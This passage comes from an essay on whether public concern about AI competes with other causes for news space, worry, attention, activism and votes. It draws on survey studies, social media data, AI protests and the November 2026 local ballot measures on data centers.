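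A sensible ranking also depends on what a government can do about each problem. Marta may think that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing the maternity ward, and still want her legislature to deal with the ward, because legislators know how to fund a hospital. Yoon and Yang's model leaves out this reasoning because it makes priority depend only on how much concern each issue attracts. A pollster could find out how common such reasoning is by asking people how harmful they expect each problem to be and how much they think the government could reduce the harm. If those two answers predicted where people rank AI, social learning would have little left to explain.

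## Whether attention to AI takes attention from other causes

People who campaign on hospitals, poverty or climate change may suspect that the public's growing interest in AI takes attention from their causes. They would be right if the total amount of public attention were fixed. Researchers have proposed that space in the news, people's capacity to worry, and their capacity to pay attention might each be fixed.

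### Three versions of the claim

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. On their account, social problems compete for places in the news and other public arenas, each of which has a limited "carrying capacity", and a problem must remain dramatic to keep its place. More stories about AI would therefore mean fewer about other subjects, and people who depend on the news for those subjects would think about them less often.

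A second version concerns emotion. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991 for the idea that worry about one risk goes down as worry about another goes up. If this idea is right, someone who becomes more worried about AI will worry less about, say, climate change, even if the climate has not improved.

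In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) compared the idea of a finite pool of worry with that of a finite pool of attention. If attention is finite, a person who attends more to one threat thinks, reads and talks less about others, but may be just as worried about them when asked.

Suppose Marta, the Ohio bus driver, listens to a radio station that spends a week covering a dangerous AI failure. If news space is fixed, the station drops a report on the maternity ward's closure. If people have a fixed amount of worry, Marta tells a pollster that the closure worries her less than it did a week ago. If they have only a fixed amount of attention, the closure worries her as much as before, but she thinks about it less.

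Attention to AI could take news space from other causes and also make people worry less about them, and each effect calls for different evidence. Counting stories can reveal competition for news space, but measuring worry requires surveying people, ideally the same people before and after attention to AI rises.

### Competition for news space

Some news space is limited. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, noted that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had added much more space elsewhere, but audiences had no more hours in the day. When pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

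Zhu tested whether issues take public concern from each other, using the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The test covered 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. Zhu counted stories on the front page of the *Times* and on three evening newscasts, and compared the counts with polls that asked for the country's most important problem. Simplified to one rival issue, the model is

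change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

where P is the share of people who name the main issue, Q is the share who name its rival, and M and N are the numbers of recent stories about the main issue and the rival. The first part is the gain from people whom coverage wins over from the rival, and the second is the loss of people who go the other way. The numbers b and c set how strongly people respond to each story.

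Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of people name AI and 30 percent name a war, and that the week's news has 10 stories about AI and 40 about the war. Suppose also that b and c are both 0.005, so each story about one issue draws 0.5 percent of the people who name the other. AI gains 0.005 × 10 × 30 = 1.5 points and loses 0.005 × 40 × 2 = 0.4 points. It rises to 3.1 percent even though the war got four times as much coverage, because few people named AI to begin with and so few could switch to the war.

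In Zhu's data, the deficit and the war did take public attention from each other, about equally strongly. War news drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the allied military buildup intensified. Deficit news drew attention away from the war around the time of a government shutdown that October. But news about either subject made people *more* concerned about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters covering the deficit or the war, who often speculated about the damage to the economy.

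Zhu concluded that issues normally compete because four of the six effects in the model were in that direction, but two of those four were too weak to distinguish from chance. Zhu also had only 16 polls and filled in the other weeks by drawing straight lines between them, so most of the weekly opinion figures are estimates. The poll question also creates some competition, since a person who has just named the war may not go on to name the deficit. The results are therefore fair evidence that some issues compete, but weak evidence that issues generally do.

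Competition for news space can affect whether disaster victims get help. In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Earthquake victims need just as much help during the Olympics, so the most likely explanation is that sports coverage pushed the disaster out of the news.

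### Climate worry and the pandemic

The early evidence for a finite pool of worry was thin. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather for the season. They rated their worry about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing about politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

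If people have a fixed pool of worry, more concern about one problem should leave less for others. But a farmer who rates four worries side by side after reading a forecast about one of them might lower another score only to show which matters more for the decision at hand. Outside the laboratory, Weber gives the example that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Later researchers found that concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008, though a recession changes many things besides how much people worry.

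COVID-19 was a better test, because a new and frightening threat reached nearly everyone within weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Comparing the same people's answers ensures that a change in the average doesn't come from a change in who answered.

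Respondents' answers did not detectably change on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, its rated seriousness "for you and your family" fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change was real and human-made. When asked to choose the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19, though the two were nearly level in the United Kingdom.

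People tweeted about climate change much less, though. Evensen and colleagues examined nearly 124 million tweets sent from the UK. Those containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent of the total in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months. Tweets containing "covid" were only about 1.5 percent of the total, so their addition can explain only a small part of the fall. Some of the fall may reflect how much climate news there was in 2019, when schoolchildren went on strike and Extinction Rebellion blocked roads, before lockdown stopped the marches.

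Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that the protests and the Australian wildfires could have raised concern about climate change between the surveys and hidden a drop caused by the pandemic. They found no sign of this in the individual answers, because people who had heard of those events did not change their minds more than people who hadn't. They asked people how serious climate change was, which is close to asking how worried they were but not quite the same.

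### Evidence for a limit on attention

Sisco and colleagues measured worry and attention separately. From December 2019 to August 2020 they collected about 15,000 survey responses in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York. They also gathered 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, conference poster). They could then check how people's answers changed as daily COVID-19 cases rose.

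The results below come from the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, an earlier version of the paper. Each number is the change in a survey score when cases rose by one unit on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 to 100 cases counts the same as going from 100 to 1,000.

| Subject | Worry | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
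| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | No clear change |
| Terrorism | No clear change | −0.02 | −0.01 (weak evidence) |

As cases rose, people thought slightly less about climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either. On Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism also fell, while attention to the economy and unemployment rose. Sisco and colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. The evidence against a finite pool of worry seems solid. A finite pool of attention has more support, but the evidence is modest because the drop in how much people said they thought about climate change was tiny, and they did not clearly talk about it less.

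In a separate sample of 5,059 Americans from April 2020, those who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about climate change, even when Sisco and colleagues compared people of the same party and ideology. A generally anxious temperament could produce this pattern without one worry increasing the other. But it can't as easily explain why, according to the poster, a person's worry about climate change tended to increase when their worry about COVID-19 did.

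Not all researchers agree. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also describe survey experiments in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered their support for climate policies, compared with discussing the climate alone. The second threat may have affected what people wanted governments to do first. Issues can compete for priority without anyone worrying less, as they do in the social learning model.

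### Climate concern in wartime Ukraine

If people have a limited capacity for worry, a war should leave them less worried about other problems. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine in September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 meant their lives had changed completely, and just over half chose 10. Respondents also said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change within three years.

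People whose lives the war had changed completely were the most worried about the weather. About 56 percent were rather or very worried, compared with 44 percent of those who rated the war's effect at 5 or below. After adjusting for age, sex, region and whether people lived in a town, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimated that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the hardest-hit group. This does not mean that twice as many people were worried. People who rated the war's effect from 6 to 9 did not clearly differ from the least affected.

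Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that a catastrophe makes people more alert to other ways in which their society could fail, but there are more mundane explanations. Some respondents tend to choose the ends of scales, answering "10" to one question and "very worried" to the next. And a family with a damaged roof and an unreliable power supply has good reason to fear a storm, whatever it thinks about the climate. No one surveyed the same people before the war, so Błaszczyk and Dyczek can't tell whether it changed anyone's level of concern.

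The survey is still hard to reconcile with a strict limit on worry, which predicts that the people with the most to worry about will worry least about the weather. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, mentions other work in which worry about climate change did fall during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

### The Iran war on Bluesky

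*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) uses records of behavior, whereas surveys depend on people remembering what they paid attention to. The researchers collected 645.5 million reposts from September 2025 to August 2026 on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. A repost shares someone else's post with one's own followers, so it takes a little more commitment than reading. The war between Iran, the United States and Israel began halfway through, on February 28, 2026, so the data cover two periods of about three months before the outbreak and two after it.

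A language model sorted the posts into five categories: the Iran war, Israel and Palestine, Russia and Ukraine, other politics, and everything else. The researchers checked 239 posts by hand and estimated that the sorting was about 97 percent accurate. They then followed individual users from one period to the next. Among the roughly 849,000 users active throughout, the average share of reposts in each category changed as follows.

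| Category | Change when the war began | Change in the next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Iran war | +2.18 points | −1.73 points |
| Israel and Palestine | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| Russia and Ukraine | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Other politics | −3.90 | −0.51 |
| Non-political | +1.50 | +2.43 |

Israel and Palestine, the conflict most closely related to the new war involving Iran, also gained attention. With changes in the other subjects held constant, a user who added one repost about Israel and Palestine added about two about Iran. The Russia-Ukraine war kept its average share, but nearly half of the users whose conflict reposts had mostly been about that war switched to posting mainly about Iran. Many switched back over the summer.

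Other political topics fell as a share of reposts, but people often reposted more about them. This was possible because many people became more active overall. Suppose a user reposts 100 things in the winter, 50 of them about domestic politics. In the spring she reposts 130, including 52 about domestic politics and 28 about Iran. She now reposts slightly more about domestic politics, but its share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A campaigner who measures only shares will wrongly conclude that she has lost interest.

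The war probably did not cause the whole decline in other politics. Non-political posts gained 1.5 points in the same period, so part of the loss went to subjects like sports and entertainment. When interest in the war faded over the summer, other politics did not recover. Some users may just have been tiring of politics. Kalashi and colleagues describe changes around the start of the war but do not claim that it caused them. English-language Bluesky users are also an unusual group.

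The disruption was greatest among people who already followed wars. Around the outbreak, 86 percent of users interested in Russia and Ukraine changed their mix of subjects more than they had in the previous period, compared with 43 percent of all users. By analogy, a major AI event might mostly shift the attention of people who already follow technology and politics.

Zhu, Sisco's team and Kalashi's team studied different decades with different methods, but in all three cases a dominant story drew attention to issues that people connected with it. War drew attention to recession in 1990, the pandemic to unemployment in 2020, and Iran to Israel and Palestine in 2026. A fixed total of public attention can't be the whole explanation, because a story's effect on another issue depends a good deal on whether people see a link between them.

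### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known argument about distraction is between people who all think AI is dangerous. Some focus on existential risk, the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Others focus on harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, fake pornography, misinformation and lost work.

In June 2023, a month after researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The scholars Alex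 Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had complained in 2016 that fears about AI's future could divert resources from its present effects.

The critics are right that a company can benefit from a reputation for building something terrifyingly powerful. They also have a point about evidence, since there are documented cases of faulty systems denying people jobs, and nobody can yet show a victim of lost control. But they also claim that one subject distracts from the other, and the editorial offered no measurement of that effect.

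Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a research center on existential risk at Cambridge, replied to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. With eight billion lives at stake, Price thinks the standard should be at least that of commercial aviation, which he puts at very roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who sets the risk aside must therefore be extremely sure that it is tiny, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

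One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. On distraction, he asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, especially since the same laws and institutions will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices.

Price makes a good case that existential risk deserves some attention, but he does not settle how much, and he accepts that time and money are finite. Caring about both existential risk and other causes is easy for a reader but harder for a regulator with twelve staff. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether the public can do it.

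### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

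Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, about either existential risks from AI, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or politics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

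The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

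An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so without a correction, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. All but one of the numbers in the other three rows are positive, whereas they should be negative if reading about extinction had distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 1, people even became more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, as though reading about one kind of harm had made the other more believable. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

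The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact. This difference just missed significance after correction. A critic could fairly say that distraction ought to appear on this measure, since lost jobs may look minor next to the end of the world. But the effect did not reappear in Study 3, which used the same question with a larger sample. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 rules out an average drop of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale. The paper's title is a little firmer than these mixed results justify, but any effect on the average reader must be small.

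Participants could give both kinds of harm a high score, so their ratings are weak evidence of which they would prioritize. The experiments also measured reactions right after participants had read five headlines. People who have heard warnings about deadly AI every week for three years may respond differently, perhaps by ignoring the whole subject.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

The critics worried about institutions at least as much as about individual readers, and experiments on readers cannot test effects on institutions. If an editor assigns her only technology reporter to cover a warning about extinction, that reporter is not available to cover a biased hiring system. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group its headlines, which removed the competition for space that Hilgartner and Bosk described.

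Legislatures have similar limits. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a session, and Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone's remark that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time. Once a foundation's board has fixed the year's budget, a grant for research on loss of control may replace one for research on discrimination. But alarm about extinction could also bring attention to other issues, for example by prompting a hearing that would not otherwise have happened, in which members ask mostly about jobs and children.

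Researchers could study this without an experiment, because committee calendars, grant lists and newspaper archives are mostly public. They could sort the entries by the kind of AI risk each one covers and check whether one kind shrank, in number as well as in share, as the other grew. Until they do, the finding that extinction headlines don't reduce readers' other worries about AI should not reassure anyone about how editors and legislators spend their time.

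### AI and causes outside AI

No published study seems to have measured whether attention to AI reduces attention to unrelated causes, such as climate change or global poverty. Hoes and Gilardi came close by measuring how important people thought other societal issues were. They don't report the result in the main text of their article, but they have made the data public, so another researcher could work it out. Kalashi and colleagues had no category for AI, so posts about regulating it would have counted as other politics, and posts about using it as non-political.

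The indirect evidence is most useful for judging whether worry about AI displaces other worries. Americans' general worry about AI jumped in 2023. If people had a fixed capacity for worry, their worry about something else should have shrunk. Worry about climate change, an obvious candidate, has held up since then. It might be higher without AI, or people may have stopped worrying about something else. Still, together with the pandemic studies, this makes it unlikely that fear of AI has used up much of the public's capacity to fear other things.

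AI can't have pushed many other problems out of people's minds. When about 1 percent of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, AI can have taken at most about one percentage point from all other answers combined. AI might take up a much larger share of the news, though, and a cause that depends on coverage could lose attention there without the loss showing up in any poll. That risk is greater for famine relief than for rent, because most donors know about famines only from the news.

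Whether a cause gains or loses attention probably depends on how closely people connect it with AI. Stories about AI often mention jobs, electricity prices and water, so campaigners on those subjects may get more attention, as opponents of data centers already have. Poverty in rich countries could also get more attention if reporters cover layoffs. Malaria probably will not, because stories about chatbots give reporters no reason to mention it.

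Wars and recessions probably take more attention from most causes than AI does. They can also take attention from AI safety, as the Vietnam War did from nuclear disarmament in the 1960s.

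## How citizens divide time, money and votes between AI and other causes

People can worry about AI and climate change at once, but an hour or a dollar given to one can't also go to the other. If AI competes with other causes, it probably competes for civic effort, meaning the time, money and votes people give to public causes. Whether it does depends partly on how much effort people put into AI issues, which so far varies greatly with the kind of action.

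### From worry to action

Verba, Schlozman and Brady (1995), in *Voice and Equality*, asked why most Americans take little part in politics. They surveyed about 15,000 people by telephone and then interviewed some 2,500 of them at length. Their short answer was that people can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. Taking part requires time, money and what they called civic skills, such as writing a persuasive letter or running a meeting. People practice these skills at work, in clubs and at church, usually without thinking of it as politics.

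Rich and poor Americans had similar amounts of free time, but very different amounts of money and practice. The same three researchers later found that people who recruit others into politics mostly approach those who have been active before. An AI campaign that recruits this way will mostly ask people who already work for another cause. AI and other causes could therefore compete intensely for activists' effort but hardly at all for anyone else's.

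Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that sent mostly white students to Mississippi to register Black voters. It compared about 700 people who went with about 240 who were accepted but withdrew. Both groups believed strongly in civil rights, but those who went had more experience of activism and more friends who were also going. McAdam also stressed "biographical availability", meaning freedom from other duties such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. His evidence for this was less direct, since nearly all the applicants were students with a free summer.

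A petition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, shows how these things combine on a small scale. Angela Huffman, who runs the farm advocacy group Farm Action, helped organize it and describes it in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Lawyers from a statewide group, Conserve Ohio, drafted a charter amendment against large data centers, so residents didn't have to do the most skilled part of the work. Volunteers handed in 301 signatures, and officials accepted 192. The organizers had first heard that 155 would be enough, but the city's charter required 212. With hours left, they collected 37 more valid signatures, for a total of 229.

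A few people there gave up their evenings for months, while everyone else gave about two minutes. Marta, the bus driver, has never drafted a law, but she could easily spare two minutes to sign a petition for one if a neighbor brought it to her door.

### One vote, many issues

Votes are harder to divide among causes than time is, because a voter has one vote for each office and each candidate takes positions on dozens of issues.

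In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), the psychologist Jon Krosnick found that people's views on a policy affected their choice of presidential candidate mainly when they considered that policy personally important. Most people considered only a few policies this important, and these varied from person to person. An issue that half the country cares about somewhat may therefore decide very few votes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October 2026 *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

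A ballot measure removes this difficulty, because a voter can decide one question without giving up anything on other issues. A Republican can vote to ban data centers and, on the same ballot, vote for a Republican candidate who supports them. CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. This is one reason to expect far more people to act on AI through ballot measures than in any other way.

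### Marches, petitions and boycotts

In the summer of 2025, a London protest by PauseAI, a group that wants to pause the development of frontier models, drew a few dozen people. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's own figure of 500 for the whole day. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described marching with thousands, but participants' impressions of crowd size are unreliable.

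PauseAI's British branch marched again on November 21. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) estimates the crowd at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds". In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched on AI companies in March and about 400 did so in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

These numbers are small compared with those for established causes. Organizers put the London climate strike of September 2019 at about 100,000 people. American University's *Environmental Equity, Conflict, & Justice* gives the same figure for a single No Kings protest against President Trump in Philadelphia. AI marches are growing quickly, but London's largest was about a hundredth the size of the city's climate strike.

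Protests against data centers are more numerous and mostly smaller. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* describes a day of action in July 2026. The Atlanta rally drew about a dozen people, and others drew several dozen, according to Techstrong.it. If the rallies averaged 12 to 50 people, total attendance was about 1,700 to 7,100. Turnout was low, but 142 is a large number of protests for one day. Americans held about 206 protests of all kinds per week in 2025, based on the Crowd Counting Consortium's count of more than 10,700 for the year, cited in *‘Very historic time’* (2026).

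Groups that rarely march do much of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 843 groups across every state except Hawaii. This is a serious level of organization, since political scientists estimated that the Tea Party, the conservative movement of the Obama years, had about 1,000 local groups, but nobody knows how many members the data center groups have. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The combined figure makes the movement look stronger than a count of cancellations would, because delayed projects may still go ahead.

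Contacting officials is probably the most common of these actions after voting and signing, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that thousands of people have gone to local government buildings to testify against data centers. Far fewer people seem to contact officials about frontier AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people who attended one of the group's events later met their members of the European Parliament. In April 2021, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they had given money, contacted an official, volunteered or attended a rally about climate change in the past year. Thirty-two percent of Generation Z adults had done at least one of these, compared with 21 percent of baby boomers and older adults. No pollster seems to have asked the same about AI.

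Signatures are easier to collect online than on paper. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 appeal for a ban on superintelligence attracted more than 100,000 signatures, each taking a few clicks. Conserve Ohio needs valid signatures from registered Ohio voters to get a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. An organizer estimated in WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) that its volunteers had gathered around 150,000 between April and mid-November. In 2023, Ohio abortion-rights campaigners turned in about 710,000 in roughly three months, with the help of paid collectors.

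The number of signatures Conserve Ohio needs will also rise, from about 413,000 to more than 459,000. The law requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes in the last race for governor, and turnout in November was the highest since 1990. The increase is largely due to the many Ohioans who turned out over other issues as well.

The largest number of people claimed to have joined any action on AI comes from a boycott. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after its rival Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that 1.5 million people had taken action by March 2. The campaign later raised its claim to 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

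The ChatGPT boycott campaign's total of 2.5 million includes people who canceled a subscription, people who pledged to stop using the app and people who only shared the news. A commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* noticed that the campaign's website counted anyone who ticked at least one of several boxes. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The 2017 #DeleteUber boycott, over the company's conduct during protests against Trump's travel ban, is better documented because Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using its service within days.

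Figures for what ordinary people give to AI campaigns are hard to find. Donors gave about $80 million through ActBlue, a platform for Democratic candidates and liberal groups, in the week after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. There is no evidence that any AI event has prompted donations on that scale.

### The data center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Supporters of limits won 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts of the measures range from 44 to 47. Part of the difference probably comes from Maine, where Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, listed four measures and Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) names eight towns. The table uses Ballotpedia's list, which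 Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026) gives by state.

| State | Measures | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Mostly bans above a certain power demand; also rezoning, reviews and incentives | All for limits, with 53% to 87% |
| Illinois | 7 | Advisory questions on new data centers | All for limits; nearly 80% in Joliet |
| Maine | 4 | Mostly temporary pauses | All for limits |
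| Kansas | 3 | Bans above set levels of power or water use | All for limits; 72% in Ottawa |
| California | 1 | Ban in Alhambra | 82% in favor |
| Florida | 1 | Ban on new or larger data centers in Edgewater | 77% in favor |
| Nevada | 1 | Allowing data centers on public land in Boulder City | Voters refused |
| New Jersey | 1 | Advisory question in Downe Township on supporting a data center | Voters refused |
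| Wisconsin | 1 | Local restrictions | Passed |
| North Dakota | 1 | Extra review of industrial projects in Harwood | About three-quarters against |

At least nine of the 40 measures, including all those in Illinois, were advisory, so officials may ignore them. Some news reports wrongly described all 40 results as bans or halts. In Ohio, 11 of the 18 communities that voted adopted bans, most of which apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Hubbard banned data centers of every size. Grove City will hold a citywide vote on each very large project, and Perry will make developers post a bond to back their promises about jobs and taxes before they get any tax break. WVXU, which lists the results in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), expects that projects with permits, or already under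 construction, will largely go ahead.

More than half of these measures came from citizen petitions, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Ottawa, Kansas, a Democrat and a Republican helped lead a group that formed in May, wrote an ordinance and gathered enough signatures to force a decision. When the city commission did not act, two residents sued, and in October a judge put the question on the ballot. The city had already ended its contract with the developer by then, according to O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, but the group continued its effort.

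*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues in an advocacy outlet, counts 265,967 votes on the local measures, of which about 205,000 (77 percent) were for restrictions. Somewhat fewer people cast them, because each voter in Wilmington, Ohio, could vote on four rezonings. No other civic action on AI except the loosely defined boycott comes near this total. For comparison, about 3.9 million Ohioans voted on the state's abortion amendment in 2023.

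The exception, Harwood, is a town of about 800 people. Construction there began less than a month after residents learned of the project, and the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. A councilman quoted in The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026) said the developer might have tried to take its land out of the town, along with the tax revenue. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a data center already under construction, approving bonds for it with about 65 percent of the vote in a turnout of 1,006. The developer had given $150,000 to the local schools, and an opponent quoted in Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) thinks the gift helped win people over.

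So far, local resistance has not visibly slowed the industry as a whole. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) reports that US data center capacity under construction grew 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026. An analyst cited in the article expects developers to move at least some blocked projects to other sites.

### Votes about AI, or about land and power bills

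Some campaigners read the results as a verdict on AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. Data centers are among the few physical signs of AI that a town can refuse. Some activists object to the technology itself. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) lists lost jobs, weaker critical thinking and human extinction among their grievances, although power costs, pollution, water and farmland come first.

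The other reading is that people were voting on land, water and electricity rather than AI. WVXU's environment reporter found that Ohioans linked data centers to the cost of living and feared having to cut other spending to pay for power. Residential electricity prices in Ohio have risen by more than 20 percent since 2024, though not only because of data centers. Huffman, who helped organize the vote in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). The person who wrote Ottawa's ordinance suggested spreading smaller data centers across several towns, which someone who wanted less AI would be unlikely to propose.

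The second reading explains more of the evidence. Organizers wrote the measures in terms of megawatts, gallons and acres. Voters in Harwood and Clarksville accepted data centers after hearing mainly about taxes and jobs, neither of which would ease a fear of losing control of AI. In the August survey that TPM described, more people cited environmental reasons for their opposition than distrust of AI.

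Still, the votes may partly reflect dislike of AI, because opinions of AI and of data centers are related. That dislike may have turned comfortable wins for data center opponents into landslides. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, puts the average margin at 49 percentage points, in places as different as conservative Edgewater and liberal Alhambra. Even half that margin would be a very good result for opponents of an ordinary warehouse or landfill.

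The vote totals therefore overstate how much effort the public has put into questions about frontier AI. The people at the November march in London who spoke to a reporter about extinction were clearly acting on those questions, but the march drew at most about a thousand people.

### Whether one gift replaces another

Data on donations are unusually good, and economists have used disasters to test whether new causes take money from old ones. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2021) used tax records to study giving after deadly tornadoes in the United States. They looked at places more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, where people might want to help but had suffered no damage. Total household donations in those places rose by over $1 million for each person the tornado killed.

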